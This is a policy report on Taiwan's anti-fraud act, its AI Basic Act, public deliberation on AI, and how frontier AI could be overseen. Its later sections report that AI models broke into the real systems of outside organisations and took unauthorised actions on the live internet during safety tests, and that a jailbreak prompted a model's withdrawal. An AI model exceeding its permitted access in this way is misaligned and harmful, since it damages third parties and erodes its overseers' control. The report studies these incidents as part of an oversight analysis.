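A platform that ignores such a notice can be fined up to NT$25 million (Shan, 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*). Foreign companies also had to name a legal representative in Taiwan by 31 October 2024, which partly addresses the participants' worry about enforcement abroad (Global Compliance News, 2024, *Taiwan new anti fraud regulations for online advertising platforms*). The ministry designated four companies: Google, Line, Meta and TikTok.

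The deepfake disclosure rule matches the assembly's views most closely, since about nine in ten participants wanted labels on AI-generated content. Even here, the ministry says only that the results "correspond to" the cabinet's draft, not that they produced it. The identity rule is weaker than Tang's original idea, which was to treat any advertiser without a digital signature as a bot. Under the ministry's verification rules, platforms can accept a copy of an identity document along with either a one-time password or a bank-account check.

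The assembly probably did more to win support for the law than to shape its contents. Before the assembly met, Tang said the plan was to take its results to the department responsible and say, "This is what the people across parties already want." Evidence of cross-party support may have made it easier for the opposition to back a government bill. But fraud cases had reached a record in 2023, and the Control Yuan found that existing law had failed to keep up with online crime. Voters were angry about scams and a cabinet plan was already in progress, so some version of the act would very likely have passed without the assembly.

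The ministry issued the first fine under the anti-fraud act on 22 May 2025, penalising Meta NT$1 million because two Facebook advertisements did not show who had commissioned and funded them, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (2025). On 30 June it fined Meta another NT$15 million. The two fines totalled about US$533,000, which is trivial for Meta, but they marked a change for a ministry that had once described itself as a regulator of none.

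### What fell by 94 per cent

Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent throughout 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". In another version, on archive.tw, the figure refers to impersonation advertisements, which are what the ministry measured.

Since 29 December 2023 the ministry has used software to scan advertising platforms for likely scams. According to its performance report, advertisements that impersonated someone fell 94 per cent, from 38,139 in the worst week of 2024 to an average of 2,278 a week in December 2025. High-risk investment advertisements fell 98 per cent, from a peak of 77,484 to an average of 1,749. These figures do not count deepfakes separately or measure the number of victims or the money lost.

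Comparing an average with the worst week also makes the fall look larger. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many impersonation advertisements as the peak, the drop would be 88 per cent. That would still be a major improvement, but it may not have been steady. In June 2025 the ministry reported fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week, according to Taipei Times. If it was using the same count, the number had more than doubled by December. A low count can also mean scammers have learned to get past the software.

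The financial regulator, however, working with Meta and Google, collected 23,330 reports of investment scams in the first five months of 2025, 7.1 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Anue, a financial news site. More reports could mean better detection, so this does not refute the ministry's scan. The public has also kept reporting scams to the ministry's site, which received about 533,000 reports from its launch in September 2024 to the end of 2025 and had received more than one million by 17 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. By then officials and platforms had taken down more than 500,000 advertisements and messages. Tang therefore went too far in telling Melbourne Asia Review, in *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, that there are no deepfake advertisements on Taiwanese Facebook or YouTube any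 more.

### Whether people lost less money

People in Taiwan lost NT$37.19 billion to fraud in the last quarter of 2024, or about NT$404 million a day, according to interior ministry data that AmCham Taiwan reports. In July 2025 police put daily losses at NT$275 million, about a third less, according to Focus Taiwan's *CIB warns public to stay alert to fake AI police, prosecutor fraud* (2025). Losses seem to have been falling, though one month is a short period to compare with a quarter. Because the act was already in force in both periods, the comparison cannot show how much the act changed losses.

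Investment fraud, the kind most closely tied to the fake advertisements, fell further. Premier Cho Jung-tai said it dropped from more than 175 cases a day in August 2024 to 86.7 in July 2025, according to Taipei Times. Even so, Ming Chuan University reports from police data that fake investments consistently ranked first among frauds over that year. Some criminals may also have switched to methods that advertising rules do little to stop, such as phone calls. Between January and July 2025, police recorded 3,114 cases in which someone impersonated an officer or prosecutor, with average losses of nearly NT$2 million.

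The totals are harder to interpret because the sources may define cases differently. In March 2025 the cabinet's anti-fraud centre reported 90 investment fraud cases and 250 other fraud cases a day, down from 186 and 314, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). By July the police count was 530 a day, which would mean the improvement had disappeared if both counts used the same definition. The critics who demanded quarterly reports cited 13,363 cases for the first five months of 2024, while Cho gave an average of 19,000 a month for the same year. A reliable comparison of total fraud before and after the act would need a single definition for the whole period.

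*Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026), an article from a US Defense Department research centre, makes the larger claim that Taiwan's anti-fraud programme halved losses from online scams in its first year, saving nearly US$700 million a month. That would require initial losses of about US$1.4 billion a month, but the interior ministry's total for the entire last quarter of 2024 was US$1.23 billion. The article also reports that suspicious bank accounts fell from 150,000 to fewer than 1,000 after AI detection tools were introduced. If that is even roughly right, changes at the banks could explain much of the fall in losses, regardless of what the advertising platforms did.

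### Who chose the question

The ministry commissioned the assembly and set its subject, and its contractors drafted the handbook, policy options and survey. Part of the assembly's stated purpose was to "advocate the importance" of using AI for information integrity, an odd aim for an event meant to find out what people thought. One proposal was that the ministry's own AI evaluation centre should test language models for information integrity, and 88 per cent agreed. Participants could say how strictly the government should treat Facebook, but the published topics gave them no comparable opportunity to discuss the surveillance powers in the same legislative package. Under amendments from January 2026, police can also give banks the identities of suspected fraud victims so that staff can warn them. This may protect people's savings, but it spreads sensitive information, and ordinary citizens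 are well placed to judge this kind of trade-off.

Someone has to choose the question for any assembly, and the organisers included safeguards. Outside scholars reviewed the handbook, which gave arguments on both sides, and participants chose what to ask the experts. Participants raised concerns that the ministry might have preferred to avoid, including how officials could judge whether content was true without suppressing free speech. Support for each of the three proposals to expand the government's role fell slightly after the discussion. The assembly was not a staged endorsement, but participants could only reject or question proposals and could not make the ministry address a different problem.

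The participants also had no way to hold the ministry to their conclusions. An agency must reply to a petition on Join with 5,000 signatures, but the assembly ended with the second survey, and the ministry then decided what the results meant. The state gained new legal powers and better tools for finding scams, while the participants learned something about AI but gained no organisation, data or right to be consulted again. The assembly also did not test whether society could stop the state, because the government and most of the public wanted the same thing, and what little resistance there was came from foreign companies.

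In April 2024 Tang told those companies that the ministry aimed to hold at least two such assemblies a year. In 2025 the ministry again took up the labelling of AI-generated images, one of the assembly's main subjects. According to its performance report, the ministry developed its approach to labelling and to automated data collection from websites through two discussion meetings, three expert interviews and a legal study.

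## The AI Basic Act and who gets to oversee AI

Taiwan's main law on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, took effect on 14 January 2026. Nearly all of its 20 articles are about what the government should do, and it sets no fines. Ministries have until January 2028 to write the detailed rules. The cabinet had moved responsibility for the bill from the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body for research policy, to the digital ministry. Ten months later, the opposition majority in the legislature made the council the lead authority.

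### From draft to law

Jason Hsu, the legislator who had helped create vTaiwan, and 20 colleagues proposed the first bill in May 2019, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章忠信, 2026), a law review article by a former official of Taiwan's intellectual property office. The Taiwan People's Party proposed its own bill in September 2022. In March 2024, days after the European Union passed its AI Act, KMT legislators and a private foundation for research on AI and law presented another draft, Taipei Times reported.

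The government's version began at the science council, which published a draft on 15 July 2024. The public could comment until 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on basic law*. The council sent its draft to the cabinet that October. On 26 February 2025 the cabinet told the digital ministry to take over the bill and later interpret its articles. According to 章, the cabinet did so because AI raised questions of national security and people's rights, and the ministry already handled risk management and data governance.

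The change did not speed up the bill. At a legislative hearing in April 2025, deputy digital minister Yeh Ning said the ministry was not ready to show its proposal because the cabinet was still assessing the funding, according to Taipei Times. In June, DPP legislators asked for the bill by 15 July. It had still not arrived when two committees met on 4 August. They agreed on only the title and three provisions, which were about promoting AI or sharing data. Huang Chien-hao, a KMT legislator, complained that the bill had been pending through three presidential terms, Taipei Times reported.

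The cabinet finally sent its bill to the legislature on 28 August. Legislators had submitted as many as 14 alternatives, according to Chuang and Kuo in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*. The act passed on 23 December.

### What the 20 articles require

The act's official text defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 4 then lists seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI:

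- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy, which includes allowing human oversight
- privacy protection and data governance
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

Articles 7 to 15 mostly promote AI, through education, budgets, subsidies, tax breaks, test environments and shared data. They also include duties to protect personal data and to help people who lose their jobs because of AI. Under Article 11, when regulations conflict, officials should prefer the reading that helps new technology and services, as long as it fits the seven principles. This article came from KMT legislators and was not in the cabinet's bill. 章 doubts it can have much effect, because a specific statute still prevails over a general one. The article also directs the government to provide "fair use" for AI developers, which only the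 legislature and the courts can grant under copyright law.

Under Article 5, the government should avoid applications of AI that harm people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or that damage social order, national security or the environment. It should also avoid applications that break the law through bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation or fabrication. Article 16 requires ministries to restrict or ban such uses "in accordance with laws and regulations", so a ban needs a legal basis in another law. Officials can act against a fraudulent deepfake advertisement because the 2024 fraud law gives them the power, but the AI act gives them no comparable power over harms that no other law covers.

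The act has no provision aimed at developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It does not require developers to test a model before release, report serious incidents or give officials access to the model. The closest thing to a duty on companies is an Article 5 rule that high-risk products must carry clear warnings. The rule applies only after a ministry has consulted the digital ministry and classified an application as high-risk, and the act sets no fine for breaking it.

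Article 17 requires the government to decide who is liable for high-risk applications and to provide for remedies, compensation or insurance. It exempts research and development until developers test a system in real conditions or use it to provide a product or service. It is not entirely clear whether the exemption covers a company that uses a powerful unreleased model only for its own work, since that may count as neither real-world testing nor providing a product or service.

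章 classes the act as soft law, like the approaches of Britain, Japan and Singapore, and contrasts it with the laws of the European Union and South Korea, which carry penalties. 章 considers the lack of penalties a smaller flaw than the act's failure to state what rights people have when others develop and use AI.

Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* praises the act as groundwork for a safe environment that protects fundamental rights. Starting with principles is reasonable when ministries don't yet know what they need to regulate, and the two-year deadline gives them a reason to find out. Taiwan's size is a weaker excuse for leaving out duties on foreign developers, because the fraud law already puts specific duties on foreign platforms, backed by fines.

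Government purchasing is a more immediate source of influence. Agencies have had the science council's guidelines on generative AI since 2023, according to DataGuidance, and Article 19 now requires them to assess the risks of any AI they use in their work. Baker McKenzie (2026) advises suppliers to prepare model documentation, test results and warnings for high-risk uses. Taiwanese ministries may therefore be able to get answers from frontier developers that want to sell to them, even on matters the act does not entitle anyone else to ask about.

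### The dispute over the lead authority

The cabinet's bill named no lead authority because Taiwan's basic laws traditionally do not. In practice, the digital ministry would have coordinated the law, since the cabinet had put it in charge of interpreting the articles. KMT and Taiwan People's Party legislators voted to name the science council as the lead authority, over the DPP's objections, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

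A year earlier, some opposition legislators had preferred the digital ministry. In November 2024, when the science council was still responsible for the government's draft, DIGITIMES reported that a rival version named the ministry as the central authority. Its sponsors included J.C. Ko, evidently Ko Ju-chun, the KMT legislator who later chaired the August committee meeting. Once the cabinet had chosen the ministry, opposition legislators backed the council instead. The reversal looks like party rivalry, although the ministry's missed deadline had also given legislators a reason to lose confidence in it.

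The result divides the work among several bodies:

| Body | Role under the act |
|---|---|
| Science council | Lead authority, secretariat of the national strategy committee, joint interpreter where existing rules are silent |
| Digital ministry | Risk classification framework, evaluation tools, advice on which applications are high-risk |
| Other ministries | Rules, restrictions and bans in their own fields |
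| City and county governments | Local authorities for the act |

Taiwan created the digital ministry partly to bring scattered technical staff together, but the new law separates responsibility for AI from much of that staff. Chuang and Kuo note that it was unclear whether the council or the ministry should manage the detailed regulations. A company with a general-purpose model could find it especially hard to tell who is responsible for overseeing it, because the same model may give medical advice, mark homework and write software, and no single ministry covers all three fields.

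An earlier failure shows the risk of dividing responsibility between agencies. The science council runs TAIDE, a project to build a language model for Taiwan, while the digital ministry is responsible for opening government data. The Control Yuan found that the TAIDE team had to gather traditional Chinese text largely by itself, without systematic planning. The team had only 58 training datasets from the public sector, and the government's open-data platform held just two of them in full. The investigators blamed the ministry for neglecting the problem and the cabinet for failing to coordinate.

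Putting the ministry in charge would have left some problems unsolved. It is short of staff, and it would still need health officials to judge a diagnostic tool. It also promotes the AI industry, just as the science council promotes AI research, so either body would have a conflict of interest in overseeing AI. An independent regulator would avoid this conflict, but Taiwan's experience with its data protection commission suggests that creating one could take years.

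### The strategy committee and the risk framework

The act addresses divided responsibility through the National AI Strategy Special Committee, chaired by the premier. Ko had proposed such a committee, but the cabinet thought it unnecessary because it believed existing meetings between ministries could handle emergencies. The cabinet already had a group for digital law, led by three ministers without portfolio and divided into four teams, for AI, personal data, data use and digital services. According to 章, the new committee takes over part of that group's work.

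Premier Cho Jung-tai announced the committee on 21 May 2026. The science council was to draft national guidelines for the committee to review. Cho also required agencies to assess the risks of the AI they used by July and to set up internal controls within a year. Ministries' rules for their own fields were due by January 2028 (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee*, 2026).

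The committee first met on 23 June. It adopted the goal of "sovereign AI", built on Taiwanese data and democratic values, and chose to demonstrate it in education, medicine, finance and justice, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (2026) reports that Cho wanted Taiwan to become known for beneficial uses of AI as well as for making the hardware. These aims concern building and using AI. The committee's ability to supervise it will depend on how often it meets, since the act requires only one meeting a year, plus special meetings for emergencies and major incidents.

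By law, the committee's members include ministers and agency heads, mayors and county magistrates, scholars, and representatives of industry and of "AI-related" private groups. The last category gives civil society a place, but the act does not specify how many seats these groups get or how their representatives are chosen. A trade association could plausibly count as an AI-related group. At the April 2025 hearing, an AI entrepreneur supported the committee but advised against including mayors and magistrates. Legislators kept them. 陳 (2026), in *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*, reported that two of the best-known mayors, Chiang Wan-an of Taipei and Lu Shiow-yen of Taichung, both from the KMT, missed the first meeting.

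The digital ministry issued its risk classification framework on 7 July, with immediate effect. CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026) describes three classes with 20 subcategories in all:

1. Flaws in the technical design of the AI system itself.
2. Problems that arise after deployment, in how people operate the system or interact with it.
3. Effects on the structure of society and on the environment.

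Ministries are to list the ways AI is used in their fields, identify and assess the risks, decide how to respond, and check whether their laws are adequate. The three classes sort risks by where they arise rather than by severity, so each ministry still has to decide which applications are high-risk. The duty to carry warnings depends on that decision. The framework came out in the same month that agencies' own risk assessments were due, which left them little time to use it.

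When legislators passed the act, they also adopted resolutions requiring studies of AI's effects. According to its *AI Impact Assessment*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs completed the first of these with the science council and the education and health ministries, and published reports on three areas on 22 March, with long-term monitoring to follow. The studies give the state more information about AI but no new powers.

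### What the evaluation centre can test

If Taiwan examines AI models directly, it will most likely do so at the digital ministry's AI evaluation centre, which predates the act. Timmy Lin, a section chief at the ministry, described the centre in May 2024 to consultants working with the British government's Policy Lab, according to a transcript on archive.tw. He said a steering committee guides an evaluation body, which decides what to test. Others build software for those tests, and laboratories use it to examine products and write reports.

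The centre takes its criteria from American, European and international standards, and from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Software can score some criteria, but others need expert reviewers or input from the public. Besides language models, officials planned tests for systems that detect objects, classify sounds, generate images or combine several kinds of data.

Lin gave no staff numbers. The ministry's team at the meeting included a specialist from the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a public research body, and a colleague from the National Institute of Cyber Security, so the centre may draw on experts from outside the ministry. The centre's original purpose was fairly modest, as Lin presented it mainly as a way to help Taiwan's more than 300 AI start-ups make products that people could trust.

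To have a model tested, a company can give the centre access through an API, a connection that lets the centre's software send questions and record the answers. This is enough to check whether a chatbot, even one using a frontier model, gives false or discriminatory answers, but it doesn't reveal the training data, the model's internal workings or how the model behaves without the company's safeguards. Tests for dangerous abilities often require access beyond an API, as well as specialist testers.

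At its April 2024 meeting with the big AI companies, the ministry also invited them to submit their language models. Lin said that all of them responded positively and that Meta and OpenAI had "tentatively agreed". Developers can still refuse under the act. Article 5 requires the digital ministry and other agencies to provide or recommend evaluation tools, and 章 expects the centre to help ministries decide which applications are high-risk. The centre can therefore test a frontier model's outward behaviour with its developer's cooperation, but the act gives Taiwan no power to demand anything more.

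An earlier joint draft by the KMT and Taiwan People's Party, which DIGITIMES described in 2024, proposed ways to monitor AI safety and report serious incidents. Officials could have learned from such reports about failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet. The final act only requires the strategy committee to hold a special meeting after a major event, which assumes that someone has already told the committee about it.

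### What civic groups asked for

The Judicial Reform Foundation, which had organised the volunteer lawyers in the identity card case, published a detailed response to the science council's 2024 draft. The Judicial Reform Foundation supported a law on AI but compared the draft to a train that could accelerate but not slow down. Its demands can be set beside the final text:

| Demand | Final act |
|---|---|
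| Name a lead authority | Yes: the science council (Article 2) |
| Set a deadline for revising other laws | Yes: two years (Article 18) |
| Oblige ministries to make rules based on the risk framework, where the draft said they "may" | Yes (Article 16) |
| Narrow the exemption for research | Partly: it ends with real-world testing or use in a product or service, but the stages remain undefined (Article 17) |
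| State what follows from a risk classification | Partly: warnings for high-risk products, with the rest left to ministries |
| Ban specific uses, such as social scoring | No: general harms only, and bans depend on other laws |
| Give people rights they can assert | No |
| Define the other key terms | No: the act defines only AI |

The foundation's proposals on procedure did well, but those on substance did badly. The government must produce rules by a deadline, but a person harmed by an AI system gains no new right to challenge it. Even the successes are hard to credit to the foundation. The opposition parties put the lead authority into the act for their own reasons, and the foundation pointed out that basic laws on communications and the oceans already had two-year deadlines. Legislators or officials may have read its comments and agreed with them, but no evidence links a particular change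 to the foundation's text.

At the April 2025 hearing, experts from universities and industry also asked for government help with language models trained on Taiwanese text. Caroline Lin, a professor of technology law, warned that existing models often wrote in traditional characters but used mainland Chinese phrasing. The final act calls for the government to improve the quality and quantity of training data so that AI reflects the country's cultures. Officials were already building a database of Taiwanese text, so the hearing reinforced an existing plan. One group of legislators wanted to protect copyright holders by making intellectual property one of the act's guiding principles, but it is not among the seven in the final act.

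vTaiwan's volunteers deliberated on AI during the same years, but there is no sign that they ran a consultation on the bill itself. Peter Cui, a vTaiwan contributor, describes their work in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*. With money from OpenAI, they asked people how AI should be developed and governed. Participants saw a rare chance to influence developers such as OpenAI, though they doubted that those developers would take them seriously. Cui also mentions continuing difficulty in rebuilding the group's connection with the government.

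Only some of the participants' conclusions resemble parts of the act. They wanted AI to respect cultural differences, and the act refers to cultural values several times. They wanted the government to encourage open-source models and to keep large companies from monopolising AI, but the act does neither. They thought the data protection law was inadequate for AI. Article 14 directs ministries to build privacy into AI systems but lets them decide how.

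Participants also agreed that the public should be able to examine things such as a system's source code. The act provides only for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output, and it protects trade secrets. vTaiwan's advice to legislators on this point was unclear, because participants in its December 2024 workshop had leaned slightly against disclosure.

The government did not use its own deliberative methods for the bill either. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* describes consultation with industry, government and academia, followed by expert meetings, public hearings and visits to legislators. It does not mention an online vote or a citizens' assembly, although the ministry had commissioned an assembly on AI less than four months before the council published its draft. Tang told the British consultants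 that deliberations in Taipei and Tainan in 2023 had helped produce a document for training TAIDE, one of the state's language models, to reflect Taiwanese concerns. If so, the public influenced TAIDE more directly than it influenced the AI law.

g0v-style participation therefore did not shape the act in any way that can be traced. Ordinary lawmaking did, and it gave the opposition more influence than the volunteers. Legislators overruled the cabinet on two points, the lead authority and the strategy committee, which shows that parliament could restrain the executive. It is poor evidence that society could, since the fight was between parties over which officials should be in charge.

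The act does give civic groups some ways to take part later. When officials develop evaluation tools, Article 5 requires them to seek the views of interest groups, companies, scholars, social organisations and legal experts, but they do not have to explain why they reject advice. The digital ministry also has a human rights working group, whose members for 2026 to 2028 include the head of the Open Culture Foundation, g0v's partner charity. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部人權工作小組第 2 屆委員名冊* (2026), eight of the 13 members are ministry officials, and the minister chairs the group.

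## From the Recursive Public pilot to the oversight of advanced AI

In 2023, a year before the government published a draft of Taiwan's AI law, vTaiwan's volunteers tried their method with OpenAI, which had offered grants for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI systems behave. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each US$100,000, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). One team combined vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation based in the United States and Britain.

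The Recursive Public pilot got its name because the results of each public discussion were supposed to feed into the next. A law can stand for years, but AI keeps raising new questions, so Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursive Public* that a single consultation with a single group soon goes out of date.

The team recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people through a Chatham House network, and 212 people in Taiwan. Participants used Polis to vote on each other's short statements. The international group discussed what should be at the top of the agenda as humanity develops AI, according to the civic-technology charity mySociety (2024). The other two groups discussed whether an AI system should give the same answers everywhere on subjects that involve both human rights and local law or culture, such as women's or LGBTQ rights. In Taiwan, about 40 people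 also met in person, and 36 more joined the online discussion afterwards.

The participants were far from representative of the public. In the international group, 52 per cent were from Britain, about 65 per cent were men, and 52 per cent worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues report strong interest in AI governance outside technical circles, but a group in which about half the members worked in the field is weak evidence of that. They also give conflicting totals. The three groups add up to 1,067 people, but they report elsewhere that just over 700 took part in the online consultations.

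### Agreement on priorities, division on details

| Group and subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International: priorities for AI | 389 | 307 | 171 |
| Taiwan: universal or local principles | 75 | 43 | 2 |
| Youth: universal or local principles | 51 | 2 | 0 |

Devine and colleagues conclude that people agree about AI in general but disagree about specific decisions. The table only partly supports this. The Taiwanese and youth groups discussed the same question, yet 57 per cent of statements reached firm agreement in one group and 4 per cent in the other. Who took part seems to have mattered at least as much as how specific the question was.

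Some of the agreement was also on statements that hardly anyone would oppose. International participants, for example, voted 77 to 3 that people need to learn about the benefits and limitations of generative AI. The young people faced a harder question and did not answer it consistently. They voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even where those laws violate human rights. But they voted 144 to 106 that in very religious countries its answers should reflect religious traditions.

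International participants wanted AI companies to report on the safety of their models. They opposed a single world agency for AI but supported a permanent global forum. At the meeting in Taiwan, most people agreed that AI companies should not decide whether their own systems' answers are biased, but they could not agree on who should.

Devine and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had promised to act on the pilot's result, whereas officials or legislators could act on the results of vTaiwan's original process. They also note that only the Taiwanese group met face to face, and that the project was too short to find out whether one discussion could usefully feed into another. For a follow-up, they recommend giving several communities some power over one concrete decision by a company.

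### What OpenAI did with the ten projects

OpenAI published the teams' code and some common lessons in January 2024. Several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, so any process that relies on volunteers risks a biased sample.

OpenAI also formed a Collective Alignment team, which it says grew out of the grant programme, to build public input into its models. A journalist at VentureBeat laughed at the idea that a company busy selling software and fighting copyright suits would take on democratic governance.

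The team's main published result, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025), describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers, with some help from AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

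This gave the public a traceable influence on a major developer's rules, whereas there is no sign that the Recursive Public's results changed any rule. But OpenAI's process left out most of what vTaiwan could have taught. Participants did not choose the questions or talk to each other, and OpenAI did not show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. The company also said that public input is less likely to change a rule the more authority that rule has within the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the firmest safety limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says public feedback has led to many changes, but the company's staff still approve every final version.

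Flynn Devine, who led the pilot report, later helped to write a scale for judging such efforts. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, borrow the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their six Democracy Levels measure how much power a company or government has handed to a public process. The Taiwanese cases fit roughly as follows:

| Level | What the public process does | Nearest case |
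|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the authority decides alone | Most decisions by AI companies |
| 1 | Informs the authority, which chose the question | The Recursive Public, OpenAI's survey, the 2024 assembly on AI |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | vTaiwan's promise to act or explain came close |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Jaclyn Tsai's original offer to vTaiwan, on paper |
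| 4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and binds the authority | None |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | None |

Join does not fit the scale well, because five thousand signatures start the process automatically, as at Level 4, but the agency can still refuse, as at Level 1. The scale also covers only power that an authority agrees to give away. It therefore leaves out the campaign against the identity card, which achieved more than most consultations by using legislators, cities and lawsuits to stop a ministry that had given away none.

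Ovadya and colleagues warn against moving up the scale too fast, because a badly informed or unrepresentative process could bind an organisation to a bad decision. A company would have had good reason not to bind itself to the votes of Recursive Public participants.

### Deciding which risks to accept

Overseeing frontier AI involves at least six tasks: deciding which risks are acceptable, getting access to models before release, testing them, responding to incidents within days, compelling companies to comply, and acting across borders. Taiwan's method is best suited to the first task. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but they have no special authority to decide how much of that risk other people should bear in return for a better model.

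Both the pilot and the 2024 assembly made this too easy, because participants could approve almost everything. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had the same problem when they used AI agents to represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because everyone already agreed. When the researchers then asked them to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, lasting disagreements appeared. A Taiwanese assembly could likewise ask participants to weigh a trade-off, such as how many weeks the public should wait for a model that finds security flaws so that defenders can fix the flaws before attackers get the same tool.

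### Seeing and testing unreleased models

g0v's volunteers could copy the official dictionary and the campaign accounts because the public already had some access to both. An unreleased AI model is on the developer's own computers, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Taiwan's AI evaluation centre cannot demand to see it either.

The United States has gone further, though with little openness. An executive order of 2 June 2026 required national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model falls under the government's new framework, according to Reddy in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government is to get access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).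 The administration reportedly completed the framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The state can therefore learn more about new models, but the public cannot check how it uses what it learns. Taiwan's civic groups faced a similar problem with the identity card, whose design became public only after the ministry had asked for opinions.

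Access to AI models is also of little use without people who can test them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The company's AI agents searched 141,000 test transcripts for such cases but missed a fourth case, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. Volunteers at a hackathon could not read a hundredth of those transcripts by hand, even if a company allowed it.

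Two outside bodies got a closer look. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic to investigate for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement can continue only if both sides consent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Britain could find that incident without waiting for the company because it had its own testers and access to a model.

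Taiwanese volunteers could still do useful work on models that are already public. They could check chatbots for wrong legal advice or mainland Chinese phrasing, as they once checked the official dictionary. This would improve products that people in Taiwan use, but it would not show whether an unreleased model can break into a power company's computers.

### Responding within days

Taiwan's government has sometimes acted within days, as it did with data on mask stocks and the fee on Bluetooth devices, but deliberation through vTaiwan or the participation officers took weeks or months. Even a response within days would be too slow for an AI agent that has broken into other people's computers, because the agent would keep acting in the meantime.

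However, the public can deliberate before an emergency, and events in the United States in June 2026 show why it should. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because it apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) rather than a formal test or an agreed threshold. An assembly could help decide in advance what the threshold should be, who may order a withdrawal, and how soon someone else must review the order.

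The legal basis for oversight also matters. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the executive order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not have imposed licensing without a statute, and an essay published by Harvard Law Review considers export controls a strained fit for the purpose. Taiwan's government repeatedly extended its electronic fence on weak legal grounds, which is a good reason to write emergency powers into law before anyone needs them.

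### Compelling companies in other countries

Uber took years to comply even though its drivers and cars were on Taiwanese roads, where the transport ministry could impose fines. Frontier developers train their models abroad and can sell access over the internet. If Taiwan made demands they disliked, they could leave a market of 23 million people at little cost.

Taiwan has more power over what foreign companies do inside the country than over what they do abroad. It has fined Meta for advertisements on Facebook, and the big platforms have accepted duties under its fraud law. A similar law could require AI companies to report incidents that affect people in Taiwan. It would be far harder to make them change how they train a model in California.

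The European Union can ask for more because it is a much larger market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which models broke into outside systems (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). Taiwan's AI act also has a research exemption.

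Taiwan also takes part in few negotiations between governments, since most countries do not recognise it as a state. Volunteers can work across borders more easily than its diplomats can. The Recursive Public drew people from 52 countries, and anyone can use its methods, but it had no way to make a government or a company follow the opinions it collected.

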